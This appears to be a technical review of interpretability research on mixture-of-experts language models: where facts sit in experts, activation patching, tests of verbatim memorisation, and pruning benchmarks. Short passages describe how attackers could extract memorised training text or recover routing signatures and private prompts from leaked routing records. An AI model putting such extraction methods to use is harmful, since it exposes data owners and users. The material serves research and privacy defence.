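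The loss rates also leave out the questions for which the method found no experts, 101 for GLM-4.5-Air and 94 for Qwen3. If those facts are spread across so many experts that the method couldn't detect them in the routing, leaving them out makes knowledge look more concentrated than it is. But for most of these questions, the method probably found no experts because it lacked statistical power. With 42 languages, it found experts for every eligible prehistory question in both models, while with 12 languages it found them for only about two thirds of the ECLeKTic questions.

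### What the control sets leave open

Neither control set matches the selected experts for router weight, and Bandarkar and colleagues report no other control that does. The selection rule causes this mismatch. To pass the threshold in GLM-4.5-Air, an expert usually needs at least about 0.01 of its layer's weight in a typical language where the model answers correctly, which is more than the even share of 0.0078. The experts in the control sets may hardly run on the question.

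A better control would pair each selected expert with another in the same layer that has the same average weight when the model answers this question correctly. The control expert's weight would be just as high when the model answers wrongly, so only the selected expert would distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If muting the control experts caused a loss of 30%, most of GLM-4.5-Air's 48% loss would come from removing highly active experts. If it caused a loss of 8%, the contrast between languages would have identified much more specific experts.

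Bandarkar and colleagues also muted the experts in the same languages they had used to select them. Selecting the experts using half of the languages and muting them in the other half would show whether the same experts matter in every language in which the model knows the fact. It would also guard against selecting experts because of quirks in one group of languages. Subtracting each language's average removes what all French questions have in common, but not, for example, the effect of a name that is spelled the same in French, Spanish and Romanian.

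Another difficulty comes from averaging the router weights over the model's answer as well as the question. When the model answers correctly, the text includes the right answer, and experts that process those words will have more weight than when it answers wrongly. The method could then select an expert because it responds to "*Homo habilis*" once the model has begun to write the name, even if that expert had no part in recalling it. Muting the expert might still spoil the answer by making the model misspell or abandon the name. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged over the whole text to avoid assuming when the model retrieves a fact, and leaving out the last layers should reduce this problem. Averaging over only the tokens before the answer would remove it.

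### Whether redundancy makes the losses too low

Bandarkar and colleagues think their loss rates may greatly underestimate how well the method finds important experts, because other routes through the model may have kept some answers right after the removal. Their evidence is that the removal also made some wrong answers right, but removing random experts corrected about as many.

An expert can provide most of what the intact model uses to recall a fact, even if other parts of the model can replace it when it is removed. In that case, the loss rate underestimates the expert's normal contribution, but not how much the fact depends on that expert. If GLM-4.5-Air can still name *Homo habilis* with some experts muted, the fact did not depend on those experts alone, however much they normally contribute.

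Muting more experts should eventually block the other routes too. Bandarkar and colleagues tried caps from 5 to 65 experts with GLM-4.5-Air on MultiLoKo and found that the losses levelled off beyond 25, partly because few questions had more experts to mute. Only 6.4% reached the cap of 65. The extra experts also ranked lower for the original route. A backup route used only when the usual experts are muted would not appear in that ranking, because the method records routing in the intact model. To find it, an experimenter would have to record the routing again after the first removal, select a new set of experts from the questions the model still answered correctly, and mute both sets together.

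The selected experts were not enough to produce the facts on their own either. Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried raising the experts' router scores in all languages, including those where the model had answered wrongly, and saw no improvement. They suggest that the experts need information from earlier layers that the model had not computed in those languages. If so, a model that fails in Bengali may be failing to identify the subject of the question, while the experts that would complete the answer are intact but don't receive the input they need.

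## Restoring a single expert's output to recover a fact

Raising an expert's router score did not help in trials by Bandarkar and colleagues. An experimenter can go further with activation patching, which involves saving the expert's output while the model answers correctly and inserting it into a run in which the model fails. This tests whether the output is enough to restore the answer, whereas removing the expert tests whether the model can answer without it.

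### What restoring can find that removing misses

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used activation patching in their causal tracing of GPT-2 XL, a dense model. They saved the model's internal values while it completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise hiding the subject, and put one saved value back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's vector at a single layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points.

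Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why restoring and removing can give different results. Restoration is better at finding redundant experts, because restoring either of two such experts in a noised run brings the answer back, while removing just one can have no effect. Removal is better when the model needs two experts working in parallel, because removing either one loses the answer, while restoring only one doesn't recover it.

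Restoration can also mislead about where a fact is stored. If expert B comes after expert A and uses its output, B's saved output already reflects what A computed. Restoring B alone can then bring back the answer, even if A stored the link from Canada to Ottawa and B only passed it on. The later a component is in the model, the more its saved output may depend on earlier components.

### From one prompt to one expert

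Lu and colleagues applied this method to single experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mixtral-8x7B. For the CounterFact prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measure the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the true answer, "Virginia", and the false one, "Milan":

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{false})$$

A gap of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and each extra logit multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probability because a component that adds two logits may raise the right answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the answer already was.

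They then add noise to the vectors for "Virginia State Route 33", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Next they put back the intact output of one whole MoE layer, but only at the last token of the prompt, and measure

$$\text{rescue} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

Suppose the gap is 6 logits in the intact run, 0.5 after noise and 1.4 after restoring the layer. The layer's rescue is then 0.9 logits, or 16% of the 5.5 logits lost to noise.

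To restore a single expert, Lu and colleagues calculate how noise changed its weighted output. If $x$ is the vector entering the layer in the intact run and $\tilde{x}$ the vector in the noised run, the patch for expert $e$ is

$$\delta_e = g_e(x)\,E_e(x) - g_e(\tilde{x})\,E_e(\tilde{x})$$

They add this patch to the layer's noised output and measure the rescue again. The weight $g_e$ is zero in any run where the router did not select the expert, so an expert selected in neither run has a patch of zero. Each run keeps its own router's selections, without replacing any experts or rescaling the other weights. In the example, if restoring one expert raises the gap from 0.5 to 1.0, its rescue is 0.5.

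Other experts in the layer might do just as well, so Lu and colleagues also calculate the chosen expert's specificity. If $e^*$ is the chosen expert and $R$ is a set of other experts that the router selected in the intact run,

$$\text{specificity} = \text{rescue}(e^*) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\text{rescue}(r)$$

$R$ contains three randomly chosen experts in Qwen3. In Mixtral it contains one.

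For each model, they collected 256 facts and used 128 of them, the discovery set, to choose a layer and an expert. They chose the layer with the largest average rescue, then the expert with the largest average rescue among those active on at least 64 of the discovery facts. They tested both choices on the other 128 facts, the validation set, to guard against choosing an expert that happened to do well on one set of facts. For a fact to be included, both answers had to be single tokens, the true answer's logit had to exceed the other's by at least 1 in the intact model, and noise had to reduce that gap by at least 0.5. Each model therefore has its own set of facts, excluding any it got wrong by this measure or that noise barely affected.

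### One expert in Qwen3

The table gives the average results on the validation facts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Layer's rescue, in logits | 0.901 (0.752 to 1.053) | 0.457 (0.331 to 0.579) |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Facts on which the expert ran | 116 of 128 | 83 of 128 |
| Expert's rescue | 0.463 (0.344 to 0.590) | 0.099 (0.018 to 0.175) |
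| Expert's specificity | 0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |
| Expert's share of the layer's rescue | 51.4% | 21.6% |
| Share if all active experts contributed equally | 12.5% | 50% |

Expert 69 accounts for about half of what layer 44 restores, four times an equal share. It still restored more than experts with similar router weight, though its advantage shrank when Lu and colleagues also made the restored vectors equally long. Among the 115 facts where they could rank it against the other active experts, restoring it had the largest effect on 53 and one of the two largest on 74. Restoring the whole layer recovered clearly more than restoring expert 69 alone.

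The gap widened mainly because the true answer's score rose by 0.394 logits, while the false answer's fell by only 0.069. This matters because a patch that damages the model could also widen the gap by lowering the false answer's score, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. The effect also depended on which fact the patch came from. When Lu and colleagues restored expert 69's output from a different fact, the average rescue was −0.032. If the patch worked simply by making the model more confident, or more likely to name any place, output from a different fact should have done better than that.

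Yet the true answer did not reach first place on any of the 128 facts. Comparing the rescue with the damage done by the noise helps explain why. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with the same expert and different amounts of noise. The last column divides the expert's average rescue by the average amount the noise reduced the gap.

| Noise, relative to the spread of the token vectors | Average fall in the gap | Expert 69's rescue | Share of the fall recovered |
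|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

Restoring expert 69 recovers about 8% of the gap between the true and false answers that was lost to noise, and this share is the same at every noise level. Restoring all of layer 44 recovers about 16% at the noise level used in the main test. At that level, noise cuts the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false answer's by a factor of about 300, and restoring expert 69 multiplies the reduced ratio by 1.6. The layer's effect is concentrated in this expert, but restoring the whole layer at this token still leaves most of the gap unrecovered.

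The type of corruption may also affect how strongly one layer stands out. Layer 44 had a rescue of 0.901, while the next best, layer 42, had 0.592. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing the subject, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text. Lu and colleagues varied the strength of the noise but did not try replacing the subject.

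### Two experts in Mixtral

Layer 19 in Mixtral stands out less than layer 44 in Qwen3. Layer 19 had the largest effect on the discovery facts, but layer 21 did slightly better on the validation facts, with a rescue of 0.496 compared with 0.457 for layer 19. Lu and colleagues therefore treat layer 19 as part of a broad band of middle layers that can restore the answer.

Expert 6 did worse on average than the other active expert, mostly because the router often did not select it. On the 83 facts where the router did select it in the intact run, its rescue was only 0.081 lower than its partner's. The published averages imply that the other 45 facts account for about 70% of its overall deficit. A larger test with looser filters also leaves some doubt about the deficit, since specificity there was −0.124 with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.270 to 0.014). The results show no sign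 that expert 6 does better than its partner, but it may not be much worse.

Restoring both experts the router had selected in the intact run gave a rescue of 0.461, almost the same as restoring the whole layer. For each fact, Lu and colleagues compared this pair with eight sampled from the layer's 27 other possible pairs. The selected pair rescued 0.303 logits more than the sampled pairs (95% confidence interval 0.217 to 0.385), a difference they call specificity of the routed set.

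This comparison favours the selected pair almost by design, since that pair could perform better simply because it contains the experts that ran. On 58 of the 128 facts, noise did not change which two experts the router selected. On those facts, the patches for the other six experts are zero, so 15 of the 27 alternative pairs restore nothing and the other 12 restore only one of the two active experts.

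In a stricter comparison, Lu and colleagues took the 70 facts where noise did change the selection and compared the selected pair with every other pair of experts that had run in either the intact or the noised run. The selected pair's average advantage was 0.176 (0.068 to 0.281). This is better evidence that both experts matter, but it does not identify a pair responsible for facts in general, because the selected pair can differ between prompts. Mixtral runs only two experts per layer, so the pair is also everything that layer 19 contributes. The result suggests that the layer's effect is not concentrated in the chosen expert, but the comparison cannot show whether it is concentrated in any smaller part.

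Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 small experts per layer may develop narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones. They present this only as a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in their training, their tokenisers and the facts that passed the filters. Testing it would require models trained identically except for the number of experts.

### What expert 69 might be doing

An expert had to run on at least 64 discovery facts to qualify, which prevents one from being chosen because of a few lucky cases but also rules out any expert that holds only a small group of facts. In each layer, Qwen3's router makes 1,024 selections over 128 facts, so at most 16 of the layer's 128 experts could qualify. Expert 69 ran on 91% of the validation facts, compared with about 6% if the router used all experts equally. An expert active on so many unrelated facts may have some general role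 in recall.

Results for different relations give some idea of what that work could be. The table shows the ten relations for which Lu and colleagues report separate Qwen3 results.

| Relation | Facts | Expert 69's rescue | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | 1.387 | 1.350 |
| Administrative region | 6 | 1.240 | 1.160 |
| Country | 6 | 1.073 | 0.910 |
| Headquarters | 5 | 1.012 | 0.988 |
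| Citizenship | 9 | 0.826 | 0.780 |
| Native language | 12 | 0.427 | 0.406 |
| Continent | 6 | 0.292 | 0.312 |
| Language used | 6 | 0.198 | 0.163 |
| Playing position in sport | 6 | 0.042 | −0.174 |
| Genre | 7 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

The samples are small, but expert 69 seems to help mainly when the answer is a place, and hardly at all when it is a genre. Its effect is not limited to one relation, though. Lu and colleagues divided the relations into five groups and repeated the selection five times, leaving out a different group each time. They selected expert 69 every time, and its average rescue on the left-out relations was 0.443.

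This pattern would make sense if earlier layers had already retrieved the place and expert 69 strengthened the signal for its name. Restoring the expert's output on the Virginia prompt would then favour "Virginia" over "Milan", and restoring it on a prompt about Canada's capital would favour "Ottawa" over "Oslo". Inserting the output saved from the Canadian prompt into the Virginia prompt would not favour "Virginia". The expert could produce all of these results without storing either fact. The patch from a different fact shows that the expert's output carries information about the specific answer, but that information could have come from its input.

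Expert 69's position makes this more plausible. Layer 44 is near the end of the model's 48 layers, and the model makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues call strong effects at that point "unsurprising" and think feed-forward layers retrieve facts earlier, at the last token of the subject. In the Virginia prompt, that token belongs to "33", where Lu and colleagues did not restore any experts. On this item, the restored signal could also be just the word "Virginia" copied from the prompt.

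Bandarkar and colleagues applied filters to a later version of the same model. These filters excluded layer 44 and were designed to remove the kind of widely used expert that Lu and colleagues looked for, so the two studies may describe different stages of recall.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) offers another possible explanation for the expert's frequent use. It reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, common words such as "the" and "in" go to overlapping groups of experts whatever the text's subject, while technical terms go to many different ones. The Virginia prompt ends in "in", so the router may select expert 69 partly because of that word. Running the expert on sentences that also end in "in" but need no fact would help test this.

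Lu and colleagues make no claim about storage. They did not remove expert 69 from the intact model, so it is unclear whether Qwen3 needs it or whether the router could use another expert instead. They also compared one true answer with one false answer, each a single token, so the results may not carry over to longer answers that the model writes freely.

Copying an expert's weights would be a more direct test of storage than copying its output. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied the weights of individual attention heads and hidden units from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, while keeping the input the same. Components in early layers appeared to be the source of the ability to follow instructions, while attention heads in the middle layers combined and passed on their signals. An experimenter could train a copy of Qwen3 on new facts, then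 copy the weights of one expert at a time into the original. If the original could then recall a new fact, the copied weights must have supplied something it lacked, which restoring expert 69's output cannot show.

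## Removing experts to test verbatim memorisation

No published experiment appears to have removed individual experts from an ordinary MoE model and measured how much training text the model could still recite. Results on factual recall cannot substitute for such an experiment, because a model could store facts and memorised passages in different ways. It learns that Ottawa is the capital of Canada from thousands of differently worded texts, while reciting a passage depends on one exact sequence of words. The evidence on memorised text is therefore indirect, and comes from tests of how much MoE models can memorise, records of their routing, and removal experiments on dense models.

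### The extraction test

In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and lets it write the next 50, taking the most probable token each time (greedy decoding). If all 50 match the original, the passage counts as extracted. A match doesn't always show memorisation, since a model could continue a list of consecutive numbers without having seen that list before. The test assumes, as Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* explains, that a model must have memorised any training text it reproduces. Researchers can check this using text from outside the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama models reproduced none of a book they had not trained on, however long an opening they received.

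A failed extraction is harder to interpret, because a single wrong token is enough to cause it. Suppose a model recites a 50-token passage from the Gettysburg Address and gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at 49 positions. At the remaining position, it gives "on" 0.52 and "upon", which appears in some copies of the speech, 0.46. Removing an expert changes these to 0.47 and 0.51, so the model writes "upon" and the passage counts as lost.

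The probability of the whole continuation gives a different picture. If $z_1, \dots, z_{50}$ are its tokens, that probability is

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(z_t \mid \text{opening}, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

In the example, $p$ falls only from 0.32 to 0.29, so a model that sampled tokens according to their probabilities would reproduce the passage almost as often as before.

Exact matching can also miss damage. If removing experts lowers the right token's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 at every position, the right token still ranks first and the model passes the test, even though $p$ has fallen from about 0.6 to roughly one in 120 billion.

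Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested LLaMA 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so it failed the usual test. Yet when it sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact passage, and a 35.8% chance of writing either that or one of two close variants. The paper also tested OLMo 2 32B, a dense model, on a large number of Wikipedia passages. Of these, 1.42% had at least a 0.1% chance of being generated word for word, and counting near matches raised the share to 2.57%.

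Cooper and colleagues measure closeness by the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to recover the original. Computing the probability of the exact passage takes about as much computation as greedy decoding, so a removal experiment could easily report both results. Adding up the probabilities of all near matches takes much more, because changing up to two of 50 tokens gives over a trillion versions.

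Partial matches matter most when exact matches are rare. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a test on 145 passages with eight attempts at each. The model never produced an exact match, but for 54% of the passages its output shared at least half of its tokens with the original. After an intervention on the model's internal values, that 54% fell to zero. Counting only exact matches would have missed this change, since there were none before or after.

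### The closest tests in MoE models

Some work on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen material, comes close to the missing experiment. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) measures verbatim memorisation of the Harry Potter books in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already memorised some of the text. But the expert-selection methods it compares retrain the chosen experts instead of removing them. As with editing a fact, making the model forget a passage this way would not show that those experts had stored it.

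*SEUF* (2024) reports that retraining one expert harmed a DeepSeek model's general performance less than retraining several, for the same amount of forgetting. One expert may have held the material, though the test used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and did not measure recitation. The paper also reports that routers can shift to less relevant experts during unlearning. The model could then appear to have forgotten something that remains intact in an expert it no longer uses.

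In *FlexOlmo* (2025), data owners train experts separately on their own datasets, so it is known which text each expert was trained on. The extraction rate for the mathematics data was 0.7% with the mathematics expert included, compared with 1.6% for a dense model trained on the same data. Neither figure measures how much text the model could reproduce without that expert. Even if removing it eliminated all extraction, the result would not apply to an ordinary MoE model, where all the experts learn together from mixed text.

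### Memorising a phone book

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested how much adding experts increases what a model can memorise. They trained small models on invented phone books that paired each five-letter name with an eight-digit number, then tested whether the models could produce the full number for a given name. The names gave no clue to the numbers, so the models could only succeed by memorising the pairs.

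The models had 12 layers, and the MoE versions had 8, 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer, two of which ran on each token. Jelassi and colleagues trained them on phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest phone book for which each model answered at least 90% of 1,000 queries exactly. The size of that phone book depended on the model's total number of parameters, and hardly at all on how many ran on each token. One MoE model that used only 42 million parameters per token did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

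Adding experts helped much less when the task was to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Performance on this task depended mostly on the number of parameters used per token. Similarly, in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text, Jelassi and colleagues found that total parameters predicted scores on questions about world knowledge but not on commonsense or mathematics. For the models trained on mathematics, they compared accuracy on 6,319 problems from the training data with accuracy on test problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was larger in MoE models than in dense ones, which suggests that the MoE models had memorised more of their training problems.

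These results show that more experts let a model memorise more data, but not how the model distributes that data among them. Suppose a layer with 64 experts holds a phone book of a million entries. If each number is stored in only one expert, removing an expert loses about 15,600 numbers and leaves the rest intact. If each number is spread over all 64, removing one expert might weaken every number slightly but lose none. In both cases, a model with more experts could memorise a larger phone book.

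Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a one-layer MoE model can memorise random examples efficiently. In their construction, the router divides the examples roughly evenly among the experts and each expert memorises its own share, so every example depends on one expert. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may find a different arrangement. Jelassi and colleagues did not test this by removing experts from the trained models.

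### Routing signatures of fine-tuning data

Another approach looks for traces of training data in the router's choices. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four MoE models, including OLMoE and Mixtral, on datasets such as 20,000 programming examples and 37,000 medical guidelines. For each dataset, they recorded the share of tokens that the router sent to each expert, which they call the dataset's signature. In three of the models, fewer than 100 programming examples gave nearly the same signature as a much larger sample, while Mixtral needed about 1,000.

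Wang and colleagues then tried to recover a signature without access to the fine-tuning data. They prompted the model 5,000 times with only an end-of-text marker and let it write 512 tokens each time. They scored the outputs by how likely each was to resemble memorised data, kept the best ten, and compared the routing on those with the routing on the real fine-tuning data.

The match was good by cosine similarity but weaker by correlation. For Mixtral fine-tuned on code, the best scoring method gave 0.988 and 0.47 respectively. Cosine similarity can be high for any two lists of positive numbers, even if their high values don't line up. Another scoring method gave a cosine similarity of 0.90 with a correlation of almost exactly zero, so correlation is the better guide.

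Even a perfect match would not link an expert to a memorised passage, because a signature averages over a whole dataset and much of it reflects the subject matter. With several of the scoring methods, the recovered signature was closer to the model's routing on other code than to its routing on the fine-tuning code. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could identify the right subject but the wrong dataset.

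Their comparison of fine-tuning methods gives a stronger reason for doubt. They trained only the attention layers in some models and only the experts in others. Training only the attention layers changed the routing more, even though the experts' weights did not change. What those models learned from the new data must have been stored in the attention layers, but it changed the routers' input and so clearly changed which experts they chose.

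*When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) reports that the list of selected experts alone carries information about whether a text was in the training data. But routing also carries a lot of information about text in general. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) warns that someone could recover users' private prompts from leaked routing records, and those prompts need not have been in the training data.

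### Removing memorised data from dense models

In dense models, researchers have removed individual neurons, the hidden units inside each layer. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with random wrong labels on 10% of the training images, so a model could learn those labels only by memorising the examples. They then removed the most important neurons for an image one at a time until the model's answer changed. Removing around five was often enough for a memorised image, fewer than for a correctly labelled one, and these neurons were scattered over several layers.

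Whole layers, by contrast, seemed largely redundant. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its initial weights, then retrained it only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the model still gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them.

The figure of five neurons probably overstates how concentrated memorised text would be. A mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, and most of what the model has learned supports the correct label. A small disturbance may be enough to switch the model's answer to that label, even if many neurons contributed to the memorised one. Reciting 50 tokens is also a much longer task than choosing one of ten labels.

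Several parts of a language model seem to contribute to recitation. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that further trained a dense model with 160 million parameters on a repeated sequence while some of its weights were frozen. When the sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, a model with only its feed-forward layers trained memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as one with all its weights trained. When it appeared once in 50,000 examples, training the feed-forward layers alone was not enough. The first result gives some reason to expect memorised text in the experts, which replace those layers. But *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads also suppresses recitation, so a component can matter for reciting a passage without being the feed-forward layer that stores it.

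In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared two kinds of memorised text. They trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories and another 100 that they repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text, then switched those neurons off and measured the loss on the repeated text and on new stories.

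Both methods made the model worse at predicting the repeated text. One removed the random strings with little other damage, but neither removed the natural stories cleanly. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model memorises natural prose partly with the same neurons it uses for language in general. They cite Chang, Thomason and Jia's (2024) comparison of localisation methods as evidence that, with existing methods, removing more memorised text does more harm to general performance. If the same holds in MoE models, removing the experts that matter for a memorised story would also make the model worse at predicting stories it has never seen. Phone numbers, which resemble the random strings, might be easier to remove than prose.

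### Training neurons to hold repeated text

Ghosal and colleagues then tried to separate memorised text from general ability during training. In their first attempt, they let the repeated stories change only one group of neurons and the other stories change only the rest. The model learned less well, and removing the first group made it worse at new stories, especially later in training. The remaining neurons had come to depend on the removed ones because they had learned alongside them. Experts also learn alongside one another, so removing an expert might harm the rest of an MoE model even if that expert held only memorised text.

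Their second design, MemSinks, worked better. In each layer, 70% of the feed-forward neurons run on every text, and the other 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons. Each training text has an identifier that switches on the same set of sink neurons every time the text appears. The shared neurons can train on all texts, and they learn what the texts have in common. What they learn about one story tends to fade as they train on others. Sink neurons run on fewer texts, so they retain more of what they learn about each one.

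Switching off all the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of its value in a model that had not memorised them. The loss on new stories stayed close to its level under ordinary training. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories. Much of the advantage from memorisation therefore remained. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss but did not test whether an attacker could still extract the text. The method also needs consistent identifiers. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases, but isolated the text less well when half the cases had errors.

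Like MemSinks, an MoE model runs different neurons on different text, but its router selects experts for each token rather than each document. The word "the" in a memorised passage may go to the same experts as "the" in any other text, and those experts keep changing as they train on other material. Ghosal and colleagues say it is unclear how far ordinary MoE models localise individual documents. Their results show that training can make memorised text removable, but this required a special design.

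### How a direct test could work

A direct test could use OLMoE, because its training data is public. Researchers would collect several hundred passages written after that data was collected, then continue training the model on ordinary text plus many repeats of a randomly chosen half of the passages, leaving the other half unseen. Random assignment makes the two halves similar in style and difficulty, so a difference in loss between them should come mainly from memorisation. Researchers should also test passages that OLMoE memorised in its original training, because a model may store text differently when it learns that text late.

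Existing text gives a less exact comparison. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* uses 20,000 memorised sequences for each model in the Pythia family and an equal number that the model failed to reproduce. The memorised sequences may be more repetitive or formulaic, which would make them easier to predict even without memorisation.

For each memorised passage, the researchers could rank the experts by how much zeroing each one lowers the probability of the first 25 tokens of the continuation. They would then remove the top experts together and test the last 25 tokens, given the original text up to that point. If the removal also impairs prediction of these later tokens, the whole passage depends on those experts. If it impairs only the first 25, each expert may help with just a few particular words. A control set of experts would match the removed ones in layer, router weight and output norm on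 the same passage.

The result could be expressed as a memorisation advantage, the difference in average loss per token between unseen and memorised text:

$$A = L_{\text{unseen}} - L_{\text{memorised}}$$

The figures in the table are invented.

| Experts removed | Loss on memorised text | Loss on unseen text | Advantage, $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 2.60 | 2.58 |
| Chosen for the passage | 1.50 | 2.70 | 1.20 |
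| Matched set | 0.10 | 2.68 | 2.58 |
| A set that breaks the model | 5.90 | 6.10 | 0.20 |

Removing the chosen experts eliminates just over half of the advantage and barely affects unseen text, while removing the matched set leaves the advantage unchanged. The last row has the smallest advantage, but only because the model can no longer predict any text. Removing just a few experts can cause this kind of failure. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a perplexity of 59.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 8.7 after removing three from the last layer. The first removal would almost certainly impair recitation, wherever the model stored the passages.

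The researchers would also need to test other memorised passages with the same experts removed, in case those experts support recitation in general.

Finally, they should try to recover the passage from the damaged model. They could give it a longer opening, which *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* found made some additional passages extractable from intact models. They could also sample many continuations, or include text from before the opening, as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) does to measure how context changes a passage's probability. If the passage returns, the remaining experts and attention layers can still produce it. If it does not, what the researchers can conclude depends on how many passages they tested. According to *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, even zero successes on 145 passages would be compatible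 with a true extraction rate of up to 2.5%.

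## What pruning many experts does to general benchmarks and factual reliability

Pruning removes far more of a model than the experiments on single facts do. Bandarkar and colleagues usually muted no more than 25 experts for a question, while deleting half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B removes 3,072. How well the pruned model performs depends heavily on the text researchers used to choose the experts and on the benchmarks they ran afterwards, so a good result does not by itself show that the deleted experts held little of value.

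### How a pruning study runs

Pruning Mixtral from eight experts per layer to four reduced its memory use from 87.9 to 45.9 gigabytes, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Mosaic Pruning*.

Lasby and colleagues followed the usual procedure to test REAP, the score that combines router weight and output length. They ran each of their smaller models on 1,024 samples of calibration text, about 2.1 million tokens in all, then deleted the lowest-scoring 25% or 50% of the experts in each layer. The router in Qwen3-30B-A3B then had 96 or 64 experts to choose from instead of 128, but still selected eight per token. They did not retrain the pruned models, so any surviving ability must have come from the remaining parts. They ran the same benchmarks on the intact and pruned models.

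### REAP's results at 25% and 50%

The table gives scores in per cent. The multiple-choice column averages eight tests, including MMLU. The coding column averages two program-writing benchmarks, and the mathematics column averages GSM8K and MATH-500. Another language model grades the writing.

| Model | Experts deleted | Multiple choice | MMLU alone | Coding | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
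| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 72.1 | 77.9 | 58.1 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| | 25% | 66.9 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 87.8 | 80.4 |
| | 50% | 51.8 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | none | 74.7 | 78.9 | 59.7 | 88.2 | 83.9 |
| | 25% | 67.8 | 70.1 | 59.2 | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| | 50% | 55.9 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 87.3 | 75.4 |

Removing half the experts lowered each model's score by about one point in mathematics and about 20 points in multiple choice. Random guessing would score about 34% on the eight multiple-choice tests, so Qwen3's drop was more than half of its margin over guessing.

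Larger models show a similar gap. With half its experts removed, the programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 66.0% to 64.4% on coding and from 85.0% to 69.6% on MMLU. Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, lost 1.3 points on coding and 13.7 on multiple choice. Lasby and colleagues call the compression of these two models "near-lossless", but only for coding and tool use.

The scores in a row do not all come from the same pruned model. Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to prune using mathematics problems for the mathematics tests, writing prompts for the creative writing tests, and programming exercises for both the coding and multiple-choice tests. Only the multiple-choice tests were therefore run on models calibrated with text unrelated to what the tests measure, which may be partly why the figures seem to show that a model loses knowledge before it loses reasoning.

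### Changing only the calibration text

Lasby and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B using C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table compares results for two scores, REAP and the activation norm, which sums the lengths of an expert's outputs.

| Score and share deleted | Calibration text | MMLU | Multiple choice | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | | 77.9 | 72.1 | 58.1 |
| Activation norm, 25% | programming | 60.0 | 60.3 | 57.6 |
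| | web pages | 73.5 | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| REAP, 25% | programming | 67.4 | 66.9 | 57.5 |
| | web pages | 71.8 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| Activation norm, 50% | programming | 44.3 | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| | web pages | 60.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
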